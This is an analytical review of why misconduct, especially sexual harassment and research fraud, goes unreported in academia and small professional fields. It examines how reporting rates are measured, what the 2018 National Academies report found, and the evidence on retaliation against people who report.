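# Why people do not report misconduct in academia and small professional fields

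## What counts as a report and how silence is measured

Under-reporting is the gap between the misconduct that happens in a workplace or profession and the part of it that reaches somebody with the authority to act. An institution that hears of few cases can stop few of them, and its leaders may assume that few reports mean little misconduct. Reporting is especially hard in universities because a junior researcher often depends on one senior person for references and the next job. It can be harder still in small professional fields, where the people who hire, fund and judge work may all know one another. AI safety, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, is one such field, and a few funders pay for much of its work. Most research on under-reporting comes from other settings, though, and much of it relies on numbers that are easy to misread.

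### Kinds of misconduct and ways of telling

Sexual harassment covers unwanted sexual attention, pressure for sex, and demeaning treatment of people because of their sex. Bullying is repeated hostile or humiliating treatment, usually by someone with more power, and need not be related to sex. Research misconduct in the narrow sense means fabrication (inventing data), falsification (altering data or results) and plagiarism. This definition excludes a wider range of "questionable research practices", such as adding an author who did none of the work.

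These kinds overlap in practice. *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct* (Horbach, Breit and colleagues, 2020) includes a doctoral student's account of a complaint to an ombudsperson about undeserved authorship involving her supervisor. She said the supervisor also yelled at her after hours and pressed her into misconduct. Whoever receives such a complaint has to decide which procedure it belongs to, and it may be counted in only one category of the statistics.

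Harassment and bullying have a target, the person who suffers the conduct, but may have no witness. Data fabrication usually has witnesses but no particular target, because the harm falls on the research record. (Plagiarism is an exception, since its target is whoever wrote the stolen text.) So surveys of harassment mostly question targets and surveys of research misconduct mostly question witnesses, which makes their results awkward to compare.

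A student who confides in a friend about her adviser's behaviour has made a disclosure. She makes a formal report only when she complains to a person or office that can act on it, such as a dean or a research integrity officer. Taking the story to a newspaper is public whistleblowing. The classic definition of whistleblowing comes from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), and *The Sound of Silence*, by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, describes it as perhaps the most frequently used. The definition covers any current or former member of an organisation who reveals illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone "that may be able to effect action". Some earlier scholars reserved the word for people who go outside the organisation. Near and Miceli include internal complaints, so by their definition most formal reports are whistleblowing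 and confiding in a friend is not.

Researchers differ in what they count as a report, and a broader definition produces a higher reporting rate even if people behave the same way. Horbach and colleagues first count a conversation with a colleague as a "softer" form of reporting, but their figures include only accounts given to a party whose task is to handle such cases.

### The steps before a report

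Near and Miceli treat whistleblowing as a process of four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who complained. Only the observer's two decisions affect whether a report is made, and each depends on several separate conditions.

A postdoc reading a colleague's paper first has to notice that two images, supposedly from different experiments, are identical. Then she has to judge that this is wrongdoing and not a layout error. Near and Miceli expect this judgement to be easier when the evidence is unambiguous and when the conduct conflicts with her own values or those her employer professes. Next she has to feel responsible for raising the matter. Near and Miceli only touch on this step in their model, noting that auditors and ombudsmen have a duty to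 report while other staff may feel accountable in a general way. Psychologists who study bystanders treat it as a separate step, because a person can be sure that something is wrong and still think it is someone else's responsibility.

She also has to know where she can take the complaint. Finally, she weighs whether the matter is serious, whether a report would stop it, and whether anything short of a report would work as well. She also considers whether she has another job to go to, or people who would stand by her, if things go badly.

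Because losses compound across the five steps, a reform can fix one step completely and still leave most cases unreported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of the people who reach each step get past it. The share who report is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the university advertises its complaints office so well that everybody can find it, the share rises only to 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

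The process can also repeat, so one incident may be recorded as several reports. Near and Miceli describe people who complain internally, get no suitable response and then go public, and others who start again with a complaint about the retaliation they suffered.

### The reporting rate

The usual measure of silence is a fraction:

reporting rate = formal reports ÷ incidents

The numerator of a reporting rate normally comes from the files of whichever office receives complaints. Those files cannot include cases nobody reported, so the denominator has to come from another source, usually an anonymous survey. The resulting rate combines two sources with different definitions, time periods and errors.

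A survey's wording can greatly change the reporting rate it measures. *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (Woodzicka and LaFrance, 2001) cites earlier research using a standard questionnaire that lists specific behaviours. Fewer than half of the women who said they had experienced such behaviours called them sexual harassment. At a hypothetical university where 100 women have had such experiences and 10 have complained, a survey that asks about behaviours gives a reporting rate of 10 per cent. If the survey instead asks "have you been sexually harassed?" and only 45 women say yes, the same 10 complaints give a rate of 22 per cent.

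The fraction reported also depends on whether a study counts incidents or people. If a supervisor humiliates a man every week for a year and the man complains once, he has reported about one incident in fifty, but a study that counts people would class him as someone who reported.

People often quote the number of complaints without the number of incidents, which can be badly misleading. Consider a hypothetical university with 200 incidents of harassment in one year and 10 formal reports, a reporting rate of 5 per cent. It appoints an independent investigator and dismisses two notorious offenders. Four years later there are 150 incidents and 20 reports. Misconduct has fallen by a quarter and the reporting rate has risen to about 13 per cent, but anyone who sees only the complaints office's files will conclude that harassment has doubled. The number of reports equals the number of incidents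 times the reporting rate, so it can rise while incidents fall. Similarly, a fall in complaints may mean that people behave better or that they have stopped trusting the office. Telling these apart requires a survey that asks the same questions at both dates. The same ambiguity affects the argument about complaint counts in effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety that tries to work out how to do the most good.

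### Why asking people what they would do is not enough

Real reports are rare and hard to study, so many researchers describe a case of wrongdoing and ask people whether they would report it. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) tested how well such answers stand in for behaviour, using a meta-analysis that pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples (18,781 people). Features of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with the intention to report than with actual reporting, so questionnaires about intentions make reporting look more predictable than it is.

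Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, points out that the pooled samples came from studies with different designs, and that several variables lacked data on both intention and behaviour. To compare the two, he surveyed 1,416 employees of companies in China, Germany and Russia. Those who had suspected serious fraud or corruption in their company said whether they had reported it, and the rest rated how likely they would be to report an imaginary case, on a scale from 1 to 5. He scored a real "no" as 1 and a real "yes" as 5. The 233 people who had faced the decision averaged 2.70, meaning that about 43 per cent had reported. The 935 people with an imaginary case averaged 3.35, which leans slightly towards reporting.

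Oelrich's conclusion is milder than the usual warning. Broadly the same factors mattered in both groups, but their weight differed. In his main analysis, fear of retaliation counted about four times as heavily in real decisions as in hypothetical ones, though the difference disappeared in a check that kept only the firmest hypothetical answers. The main result conflicts somewhat with the meta-analysis, where the links to real behaviour were weaker. One possible reason is that Oelrich's witnesses were looking back, and people who stayed silent may remember more fear than they felt. Either way, hypothetical answers can suggest what matters to people who might report, but they are a poor guide to how many will.

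Woodzicka and LaFrance ran an experiment comparing how women expect to respond to harassment with how they do respond. They had 197 young women read about a job interview in which a man asks, among other things, whether people find them desirable. They then put 25 women through an interview they believed was real, with the same questions. Of the women who imagined the interview, 68 per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one of the three harassing questions, but none of the 25 interviewed did. The women who imagined it expected anger far more often than fear (27 against 2 per cent), while 40 per cent of those interviewed felt some fear and 16 per cent felt anger.

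The experiment provides limited evidence about formal reports. Only 6 per cent of the first group thought they would report the man to a supervisor, and nobody in the second group reported him. But if the true rate were 6 per cent, a group of 25 would still produce no reports about one time in five.

A person may refuse to take part in misconduct and still not report it to anyone in charge. In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo had an experimenter make an unethical request of 149 participants. 77 per cent complied, 14 per cent refused, and the remaining 9 per cent or so reported him.

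### Rates for research misconduct

In 2006 a survey asked scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, about misconduct in their own departments. Titus, Wells and Rhoades (2008), in *Repairing research integrity*, found that 8.7 per cent of respondents had observed or had direct evidence of at least one suspected incident between 2002 and 2005. Someone had reported about 58 per cent of the incidents to institutional officials, while 37 per cent had gone unreported.

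The same survey shows how much the reporting rate can change when reports and incidents are counted from different sources. The US Office of Research Integrity, the federal body that oversees such cases, commissioned the survey because it was seeing only about 24 cases a year, according to *Survey*, a news release on the 2,212 responses (Fisher, 2008). *US research fraud poll sparks alarm* (Gill, 2008) gives the resulting national estimate of 2,325 possible cases a year, of which 1,350 led to a report. The reporting rate is 58 per cent if both figures come from the survey, but about 1 per cent if the office's 24 cases are used as the number of reports.

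Universities may dismiss or settle many complaints before a federal office hears of them, and some of the scientists' suspicions were surely mistaken, which would explain some of the gap between the two figures. The 58 per cent figure probably makes the profession look slightly better than it is, since the respondents held their own grants and so had more standing than most doctoral students.

A newer survey breaks the rate down by type of misconduct. Horbach and colleagues drew on a 2017 questionnaire at eight European universities and analysed 194 written accounts from people who had witnessed misconduct or learned of it.

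| Type of misconduct | Accounts | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 13 | 85% |
| Plagiarism | 60 | 63% |
| Falsification | 14 | 43% |
| Disputed authorship | 49 | 33% |
| Cherry-picking of results | 28 | 32% |

The pattern fits the second of the five steps. Everybody agrees that inventing data is wrong, but a doctoral student who had seen a colleague rerun analyses until one gave a significant result did not report it because the practice was "not actually forbidden". The percentages are not very reliable. The figure for fabrication comes from 13 accounts. The 194 respondents were under 1 per cent of the academic staff at the eight universities. Professors, who reported more often than anyone else, made up 32 per cent of respondents but 12 per cent of staff. The questionnaire also asked whether the case had led to a report and by whom, so some of the "yes" answers may describe a report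 that someone else made.

Definitions affect the count of incidents as much as the count of reports. In *NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*, a survey of researchers with fellowships from the US National Science Foundation, 12 per cent had first-hand knowledge of misconduct by colleagues. In *The workplace culture, mental health and wellbeing*, 19 per cent of the 273 early- and mid-career health academics surveyed had direct evidence of misconduct in their department over three years. That is more than twice the share Titus and his colleagues found, but most of these 52 people had seen breaches of authorship rules. Fabrication, falsification and plagiarism had each been seen by fewer than 10 respondents.

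Surveys of sexual harassment in universities find reporting rates far below the 58 per cent that the survey of US scientists found for research misconduct. Part of that difference may depend on whether the person reporting was the target or a witness. In *A cross-sectional study examining perceptions of discriminatory behaviors*, veterinary students on clinical placements had told nobody about 86 per cent of the discrimination they experienced and 76 per cent of the discrimination they witnessed. The samples were small, so the difference between these two figures could be due to chance.

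The measured reporting rate also depends on how many people know of an incident. If each person who knows has a 15 per cent chance of reporting it, an incident known only to its target will be reported 15 per cent of the time. If five members of a laboratory know that a colleague invented data, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 56 per cent, close to what Titus and his colleagues found. Real colleagues do not decide independently, and some stay silent because they expect another to speak. But a survey that counts incidents reported by anyone will show a higher rate than one that asks each target what she did, even if individuals are equally reluctant to report.

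## What the 2018 National Academies report found

*Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018) is a long review of sexual harassment in American science, engineering and medicine. A 21-member committee of the National Academies, private institutions that advise the United States on scientific questions, published it that June. The report examines how often women in these fields are harassed and how harassment affects their health and careers, and it tries to explain why so few of them complain to their universities.

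Paula Johnson, president of Wellesley College, and Sheila Widnall, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the committee. The other members included engineers, a psychiatrist, a former congresswoman and a data scientist from Intel. The National Science Foundation was the main funder, and several other federal agencies and three private charities contributed. Outside experts reviewed the draft before publication.

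Four committee members (Lilia Cortina, Vicki Magley, John Pryor and Kathryn Clancy) had done some of the research under review. They knew the subject well but were also judging their own field's methods. The committee called one questionnaire the gold standard for measuring harassment, citing a 2008 review by Cortina and Jennifer Berdahl. The figure of 25 per cent for formal reports at work comes from the same review.

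### The surveys and interviews

Most of the evidence came from existing research, some of it from the 1980s. The committee added results from surveys of students in two large university systems, and it commissioned interviews with women who had experienced harassment.

The University of Texas System's *Cultivating Learning and Safe Environments (CLASE) Study* surveyed students at 13 institutions, starting in late 2015. Of the students invited, 26 per cent started the questionnaire, but only 14 per cent at the academic institutions and 13 per cent at the medical ones completed it. The 28,270 participants made up about 12 per cent of all enrolled students. Only about 19,200 of them answered the questions about harassment by staff, partly because one version of the questionnaire left those questions out.

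Penn State used the same questionnaire and got a higher response rate. The National Academies report that 2,945 of 11,023 undergraduates answered (27 per cent), as did 1,637 of 4,000 graduate and law students (41 per cent) and 411 of 889 students at the medical college (46 per cent).

Kevin Swartout, who chairs the group that developed the questionnaire, analysed the Texas answers for the committee. His *Consultant Report on the University of Texas System Campus Climate Survey* found that 20 per cent of students had experienced harassment by a member of staff. The figure was 22 per cent for women and 15 per cent for men. Among women, it reached 27 per cent in engineering and 47 per cent in medicine. Inside Higher Ed reported higher rates at Penn State, with 33 per cent for female undergraduates, 43 per cent for female graduate students and over 50 per cent for female medical students.

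One often-repeated comparison from the Texas data is wrong. The committee wrote that female medical students were 220 per cent more likely to experience harassment by staff than women outside science, engineering and medicine. That figure comes from Swartout's odds ratio of 3.2, which compares odds rather than likelihoods. The medical students' rate of 47 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.47 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.89. Dividing by 3.2 gives odds of 0.28 for the comparison group, or a rate of about 22 per cent. The medical students were therefore a little over twice as likely to experience harassment by staff, which is still a large difference.

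Low response rates matter more than this slip. Students who had experienced harassment may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate the figures. The University of Texas System did not advertise the survey as a study of victims, and it weighted the answers to match the student body by gender, ethnicity and year of study. But this weighting cannot correct the figures if harassed women were more likely to answer than other women. The Penn State results offer some reassurance, since more students answered there and the harassment rates were higher. But these are different universities, so the comparison is weak.

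The true reporting rate, however, could be even lower than the survey suggests, because students who distrust the university may ignore its survey as well as its complaints office.

RTI International, a research organisation, carried out the interviews, which Lindquist and McKay (2018) describe in *Sexual Harassment Experiences and Consequences for Women Faculty*. The team recruited through professional organisations, and 340 women filled in a screening questionnaire. Of these, 65 were eligible. The team contacted 48 of them and interviewed 40 for about an hour each. Half of the interviewees worked in the sciences and the rest in engineering or medicine.

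The interviews cannot establish a reporting rate because they covered only 40 volunteers. All 40 still held academic jobs, so the sample excludes women who left academia because of harassment. Lindquist and McKay also could not rule out that women who already cared about gender equality were more likely to volunteer. The interviews are more useful for showing how complaints stall, which surveys rarely record.

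### What the committee counted as harassment

The report defines sexual harassment as three kinds of behavior. *Gender harassment* is hostile, demeaning or excluding treatment of people because of their gender, such as telling a colleague that women are not clever enough for science. *Unwanted sexual attention* means unwelcome advances, ranging from persistent requests for dates to assault. *Sexual coercion* means making a professional or educational benefit, such as a job or a grade, depend on sexual activity.

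Most harassment under this definition is gender harassment, because sexist remarks are much more common than advances or threats. In the Texas survey, 17.4 per cent of students had experienced sexist hostility from staff and 7.7 per cent crude sexual remarks or behaviour, both of which count as gender harassment. Only 3.1 per cent had experienced unwanted sexual attention, and 1.3 per cent coercion. The National Academies also cite a study of women in the military and the law, two heavily male professions, in which nine in ten of those harassed had experienced gender harassment with little or no sexual attention.

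The wording of survey questions also affects the measured rate of harassment. In a meta-analysis by Ilies and colleagues (2003), 58 per cent of women had experienced harassing behaviour at work, but only 24 per cent said yes when asked about "sexual harassment" by name.

The definition is very broad. One of the 16 items in the Texas questionnaire is being treated "differently" because of one's sex, which need not be hostile. The choice of definition can greatly affect the measured rate. A 2012 survey by the US armed forces found that over 40 per cent of servicewomen had experienced crude or sexist behaviour within a year. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, later counted only behaviour that met the legal definition, which requires it to be severe or pervasive, and arrived at 21.4 per cent for all sexual harassment.

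The committee concluded that gender harassment can do as much damage as other kinds of sexual harassment. When it is severe or frequent, it can harm work and mental health as much as an isolated case of sexual coercion. These effects do not depend on whether a woman calls the behaviour harassment. The committee also accepted that much of this behaviour is not illegal. It set aside students' answers about harassment by other students because the questions could not separate unwelcome conduct from joking and flirting among friends.

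This reply is a good reason to study gender harassment, but not to use a single reporting rate for all three categories. Few people would expect a student to file a complaint about one sexist joke, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often students report the worst cases. Only 2.2 per cent of harassed students in the Texas system reported to their institution. If this rate held for the 3,831 students harassed by staff, they would have made about 84 reports. Of these students, 240 had experienced coercion. If they made all the reports, their reporting rate would be 35 per cent, but if reports were spread evenly across all 3,831 students, only about five of the 240 would have reported.

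The truth is probably in between, since official complaints tend to concern advances and coercion. But even in the most favourable case, about two-thirds of the students who experienced coercion did not report it.

### What people do instead of reporting

Women who experience harassment mostly try to get away from it or put up with it. Magley (2002) analysed seven sets of survey data covering more than 15,000 women. In one set, 74 per cent avoided the harasser, 73 per cent detached themselves psychologically, and 70 per cent endured the situation without trying to resolve it. About 30 per cent tried to appease the harasser by making an excuse for his behaviour. Many women responded in more than one of these ways.

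Most targets of sexual harassment tell somebody about it, but most do not file a formal report. According to Cortina and Berdahl's review, between 50 and 70 per cent turn to friends, and about a third talk to their family. About a third raise the matter informally with a supervisor, and about a quarter file a formal report with their employer.

The National Academies also collected reporting rates at universities from a study of university staff by Schneider, Swan and Fitzgerald (1997), a study of graduate students by Rosenthal, Smidt and Freyd (2016), a 2005 survey of undergraduates by the American Association of University Women, and the Texas survey. For comparison, the table also includes a 2016 survey of US federal employees.

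| People who had experienced harassment | Made a formal report |
|---|---|
| Employees in general (2008 review) | 25% |
| Federal employees (2016) | 11% |
| Undergraduates (2005) | 7% |
| Graduate students (2016) | 6.4% |
| University faculty and staff (1997) | 6% |
| Students in the Texas system (2015) | 2.2% |

All four university figures are far below the general figure for employees. This is consistent with reporting being harder in universities, but the studies used different questions and definitions, so the exact gaps are not very informative. The 7 per cent figure for undergraduates includes anyone who told a college employee, and some of those employees may have had no power to act. In the Texas system, 3.2 per cent of harassed students had told someone in a position of authority, and 2.2 per cent had reported to the institution.

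Some of the numbers are also small. Rosenthal and her colleagues surveyed 525 graduate students, so 6.4 per cent would be at most 34 people, even if every student had experienced harassment. The committee also noted that women of colour report even less often than white women, a difference that an average hides.

The oldest figure in the table was 21 years old when the committee published it. The committee defended its use of old studies by arguing that there was no reason to expect some findings to change. Its example was that people who experience more harassment like their jobs less, which researchers have found repeatedly for 30 years. This argument works better for a correlation like that one than for reporting rates, which can change with the law, public attitudes and how universities treat complaints.

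In 1980, 42 per cent of male federal employees thought that unwanted sexual remarks at work were sexual harassment, and by 2016, 94 per cent did. Yet only about 11 per cent of the federal employees who said in the 2016 survey that they had been harassed had taken any formal action. The committee concluded that people stay silent because they are reluctant to act, not because they fail to recognise harassment.

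That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. It is easier to agree in a survey that certain remarks are harassment than to use the word about a colleague one sees every day. In other studies, fewer than 20 per cent of the women who had experienced harassing behaviour at work described it as sexual harassment. Most of those studies are old, and people may be readier now to call their own experiences harassment. All the rates in the table also predate late 2017, when the #MeToo movement led many women to speak publicly about harassment.

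### Why so few complain

The committee gave separate explanations for why harassment is common in academic science and why targets keep quiet about it, though the two overlap. It named four conditions that raise the risk of harassment:

- men hold most of the positions of power
- the organisation tolerates harassment
- trainees depend on senior staff
- people work for long periods in isolated places, such as laboratories, hospitals and field sites

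The committee considered an institution tolerant of harassment if it does not take complaints seriously, does not punish offenders or does not protect the people who complain. This affects reporting because people see what happened to earlier complaints. One woman told researchers that after she complained about her adviser, the department gave her no choice but to leave. The adviser took on three new students the following year. In the RTI interviews, colleagues often knew who the harassers were and warned newcomers about them, but also said that trying to do anything was useless.

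Many of the women interviewed went to their supervisor before, or instead of, using the university's formal process. As Lindquist and McKay found, supervisors sometimes sympathized and sometimes played the matter down, but they rarely acted, and many complaints went no further. An assistant professor of engineering whose department chair was harassing her went to the dean, who suggested a three-way meeting to settle their differences. She was too frightened to attend because the chair had already started pressuring her by giving her an extra course to teach.

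Some people who received complaints made things worse. A woman in medicine said that when she was a resident (a doctor in specialist training), she reported harassment to the director of the site where she worked. He told her she might have more friends if she stopped whining, and then began giving her failing marks. The women generally expected some punishment for reporting, and their most common reason for staying silent was that a complaint would hurt them more than it would help. An assistant professor of biology thought a complaint would damage her career and not her harasser's, because he had a big laboratory and brought in many grants.

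Most of these women stopped near the end of the five steps before a report. They knew that something was wrong, although some had taken a while to recognise it, and many knew whom to tell. They stayed silent because they had weighed the likely results of reporting. Explaining what harassment is, or advertising a university's complaints office, would do little for them.

The National Academies list four features of academic science that discourage people from speaking up. The first is that careers depend on advisers and mentors. A graduate student's project, salary and recommendations may all come from one adviser, and if she leaves his laboratory she may have to begin a new line of research or apply to another doctoral programme. The second is the belief that science rewards the best people, which makes a woman whose work suffers because of harassment look like a weaker scientist, both to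 others and to herself. The third and fourth are the "macho" culture of some fields and the informal networks through which women warn one another. These warnings may protect the women who hear them, but they also leave those women with fewer places to work, because they avoid certain laboratories.

Dependence cannot fully explain why people do not report harassment. Among the female graduate students in Rosenthal's study, 38 per cent had experienced harassment from staff, but 58 per cent had experienced it from other students. Fellow students do not control funding or write references, so doubts about whether the university would act, or worries about losing friends, seem more likely to matter in such cases. The RTI interviews provide little evidence on this because the interviewees were all faculty members, and the researchers found the greatest sense of powerlessness among junior women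 whose harassers were senior.

The report's explanation also largely leaves out men. The committee's task was to study women, who experience harassment more often. But about 27 per cent of the students in Swartout's analysis who had experienced harassment by staff were men (1,025 students). Some research suggests that men who seem insufficiently masculine to their colleagues are more likely to be harassed. They may have their own reasons for not reporting, such as embarrassment, and interviews with women would not uncover these.

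### The part played by the law

The committee argued that the law had pushed universities towards protecting themselves. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans sex discrimination at work, and Title IX bans it in education. Courts often look at whether an employer took reasonable care to prevent harassment and dealt with it promptly. A university can show such care by having a policy, a complaints procedure and a training course, even if none of them reduces harassment.

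Training is the clearest example. Research had not shown that it prevents harassment, and some courses had made matters worse. A university that tested its own course would probably find that it did not work and could then no longer claim in court that the course was a reasonable precaution, so not testing is legally safer.

The law also assumes that a target will complain promptly and without worrying about retaliation. The retaliation studies the committee reviewed suggest this is unrealistic. Confidential settlements add to the problem by allowing someone who has harassed several people to move to another institution without his new colleagues knowing about the harassment.

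The committee acknowledged that most of the research it relied on was correlational, which seriously limits its explanation. For example, surveys show a link between harassment and an organisation's tolerance of it. This may be because tolerance encourages harassers, as the committee believed, but it could also be because women whose own complaints went nowhere describe their departments as tolerant.

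A few experiments help with this problem, but they concern the causes and effects of harassment, not the decision to report it. Pryor and colleagues (1993) found that men were less likely to harass when the authority figures around them did not accept such behaviour. Other experiments showed that sexist comments caused physical signs of stress in women. The evidence on reporting is mainly the reasons people give for their own decisions. These accounts deserve weight, particularly when women in different fields and at different career stages give the same reasons, but they cannot show how many more people would report if one of those reasons disappeared.

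### The recommendations

The committee recommended spreading out the power that one senior scientist has over a trainee. It suggested that universities consider giving each student a committee or network of mentors, and paying students through the department instead of only through their adviser's grant.

A doctoral student's adviser may supervise her thesis, pay her from his grant and write her main reference. If she complains of harassment and the university removes him, she may lose her salary, her project and the reference. Under the committee's proposals, the department would pay her, and two other professors would know her work well enough to recommend her. She could also tell one of them about the harassment without starting a formal process. The committee also wanted universities to guarantee trainees' funding when a funder withdraws a grant because of the lead scientist's harassment.

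The stated aim of this recommendation was to reduce harassment. We can only infer that it would also increase reporting, though the inference is reasonable because it removes some of the drawbacks of reporting that the interviewees described. But the adviser may keep his influence even if his formal duties are shared. If the other two professors rely on his laboratory or are in awe of his reputation, the student is not much better off.

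Several other recommendations deal with reporting more directly. The committee wanted universities to offer targets counselling, legal help and career support whether or not they file a formal report, and to give them less formal ways to record what happened. It asked universities to tell complainants the outcome, and to publish each year how many complaints they had received and resolved. It also said that penalties should increase with the seriousness of the conduct and should never be something a professor might enjoy, such as a lighter teaching load.

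The report also recommended that lawmakers strengthen protection against retaliation, stop confidential settlements from hiding past findings, and ban contracts that force discrimination claims into private arbitration. It recommended that universities measure harassment with regular anonymous surveys instead of counting complaints.

These proposals are sensible responses to the reasons people give for staying silent, but in 2018 there was little direct evidence that they would work. The committee listed informal reporting routes, mandatory reporting and protection from retaliation among the measures that needed more research. A university could test co-supervision fairly cheaply by introducing it in some departments a few years before others and running the same anonymous survey in all of them, with questions about reporting as well as harassment.

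According to the American Educational Research Association's *National Academies' Report Calls on Academic Institutions to Overhaul Campus Culture*, the National Science Foundation announced in February 2018 that universities would have to inform it when they found that a lead scientist or anyone else on one of its grants had committed harassment. This announcement came before the committee published its report, and it partly addressed the committee's criticism that federal agencies left such matters to the universities they fund.

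The effect of such a rule on reporting is hard to predict. It may encourage a target to report by showing that a finding of misconduct will have consequences even for a scientist whose university wants to protect him. But it also gives the university a financial reason to avoid making a finding, and it gives a student paid from the grant a new reason to keep quiet. The rule is therefore more likely to help where the university has already promised to keep paying the student.

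## Fear of retaliation, doubt that it will help, and deference

Many of the women interviewed for the National Academies said they stayed silent because they thought a complaint would hurt them and did not expect the university to do anything about it. Research on workplaces suggests that some people also stay silent because they feel it is not their place to challenge a superior. These reasons call for different remedies. A rule against retaliation does little for a student who expects the dean to ignore her complaint. If she instead expects to lose her job before the investigation ends, the university's record of firm action will not help her much.

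Fear of retaliation is the expectation that a report will bring harm, either official (dismissal, a bad review) or social (shunning, a damaged reputation). Futility is the belief that a report would change nothing. Deference is reluctance to challenge people because of their position, even when a challenge would be safe and effective. Fear and futility are predictions that evidence can show to be wrong, but evidence about a complaints procedure may not affect deference, which is a view of how juniors ought to behave.

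One way to tell fear, doubt and deference apart is to ask what would change a person's mind. Suppose a postdoc knows that the head of her laboratory has falsified a figure. If she would report him once she had a permanent job elsewhere, fear is probably stopping her. If she would report him after seeing the university act on a similar case, she doubts that reporting would help. If neither would make a difference but she would tell the dean everything if he asked, deference is the most likely explanation, because his question gives her permission to speak. A researcher could vary these conditions at random in a written scenario, and the answers could at least show which condition mattered most.

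Most surveys do not separate these reasons cleanly. *Sexual Harassment in Organizations*, Cortina and Berdahl's 2008 review, attributes reluctance to report mainly to fear, but its list of fears includes disbelief and inaction, which are closer to doubt that reporting will help. The National Academies cite studies in which students avoided the campus complaints office because they did not know how to proceed or because they expected reprisals, a bad outcome or a breach of confidentiality. One person can easily have several of these reasons. They strengthen one another, since an office that ignores complaints is unlikely to protect the people who make them.

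Cortina and Berdahl note that many targets only want the behaviour to stop and do not want an investigation or a punishment. These people might avoid a formal procedure even if it were safe and effective.

### What happens to people who speak up

Bergman and colleagues (2002), in *The (Un)reasonableness of Reporting*, analysed a survey of 6,417 men and women in the US military. Reporting sexual harassment did not improve people's job satisfaction or psychological health, and sometimes made them worse. Reporting itself no longer explained this harm once the statistical model included whether the organisation had put things right, played the complaint down or retaliated.

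This gives some reason for hope, because an employer can change how it responds. DEOMI's *Retaliation Risk and Protective Factors* (2024), a guide from the US military's equal opportunity institute, cites the study to support its advice that a climate that encourages reporting can reduce fear of retaliation. But the study was a survey and did not test whether improving the climate reduces fear.

In 2015, Mindy Bergman told a task force of the EEOC, the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, that helpful and hurtful responses to reports of harassment each occurred about half the time. She said that even a remedy did not undo the damage of the harassment, and concluded that, for a person's own well-being, reporting was a gamble not worth taking.

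*Raising Voice, Risking Retaliation* (Cortina and Magley, 2003) surveyed 1,167 US federal employees about mistreatment at work. According to the National Academies, employees who spoke up experienced more retaliation if they were of lower rank or had been mistreated more often. The National Academies also cite earlier research in which retaliation was more likely and more severe when the harasser had more power than the target.

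For research misconduct, the best-known evidence is *Consequences of Whistleblowing for the Whistleblower in Misconduct in Science Cases*, a 1995 survey that Lubalin, Ardini and Matheson carried out for the US Office of Research Integrity. They approached people who had made allegations in cases that were already closed. About two-thirds of the 68 who replied described at least one negative consequence. Counter-accusations and pressure to drop the allegation were among the most common, and fewer people had lost a position. Most nevertheless said they would come forward again. This suggests that reporting is not always a mistake, although people who regretted it may have been less willing to answer the survey.

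Retaliation can occur without a wish for revenge. Bullock (2021) points out that an employer who learns of harassment often still employs both people, and may think that separating them will end the problem. If the harasser is worth more to the employer, the employer has a reason to move the target. In a university, a student might leave the laboratory and her project while the professor with the large grant stays. Even if the professor has done nothing to her since the complaint and the dean believes the move helped her, she is worse off for having reported.

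### Where the 75 per cent figure comes from

According to the EEOC task force's report, which cites Cortina and Magley's study, 75 per cent of employees who "spoke out against workplace mistreatment" suffered retaliation. The figure is widely quoted as applying to people who report harassment, a much smaller group. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, for example, took it from the report and ran the headline *75 percent of workplace harassment victims who complain face retaliation, study finds*.

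The 75 per cent figure does not measure how often formal reports of sexual harassment lead to retaliation. It covers interpersonal mistreatment, which includes ordinary rudeness as well as harassment. Speaking out could mean confronting the person responsible without complaining to anyone in authority, and retaliation could be social as well as professional. The figure could include an employee who told a colleague to stop interrupting her and was then ignored by him for a month.

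The number is also uncertain. The EEOC's report gives 75 per cent, but *Sexual Harassment in Organizations*, which Cortina co-wrote, gives the result of her own earlier study as two-thirds. One figure may be a mistake, but the EEOC's report cites a specific page, so the two may instead count slightly different groups. Either way, a majority of those who spoke out in this one group of federal employees experienced some kind of retaliation.

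Other estimates differ far more. Bullock found that more than 70 per cent of the harassment claims filed with the EEOC included a charge of retaliation. This is weak evidence of how often retaliation follows a complaint, because a charge is an allegation and people who go to a federal agency are a small and unusual group. Employees whose complaint ended well have little reason to file a charge.

Whistleblowers Blog describes a US survey from about 2009 in which 15 per cent of employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation. Those who had experienced it reported being excluded from decisions and work (62 per cent), getting the cold shoulder (60 per cent), losing promotions or raises (43 per cent) and being demoted (18 per cent). Among employees who felt extreme pressure to compromise their standards, the retaliation rate was 59 per cent.

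The same organisation, under a later name, found a rate of 46 per cent in 2023, according to BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct*. Retaliation may have increased, but a threefold rise in 14 years suggests that changes in the questions or the sample also contributed.

| Whom the figure covers | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employees who spoke out about mistreatment (2003) | Work-related or social retaliation | 67% or 75% |
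| Whistleblowers in research misconduct cases (1995) | Any negative consequence | About 67% |
| Harassment claims filed with the EEOC | An additional charge of retaliation | Over 70% |
| Current employees who reported misconduct (about 2009) | Retaliation, by their own account | 15% |
| Employees who reported wrongdoing (2023) | Retaliation, by their own account | 46% |

The rates in this table show that retaliation is common enough for fear of it to be reasonable in many workplaces, but no single rate is a good estimate of the risk a particular student or postdoc would face.

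### The people these studies cannot see

Everyone who described retaliation in these studies had spoken up. Those who stayed silent might have fared better or worse if they had spoken up, and no survey can show which.

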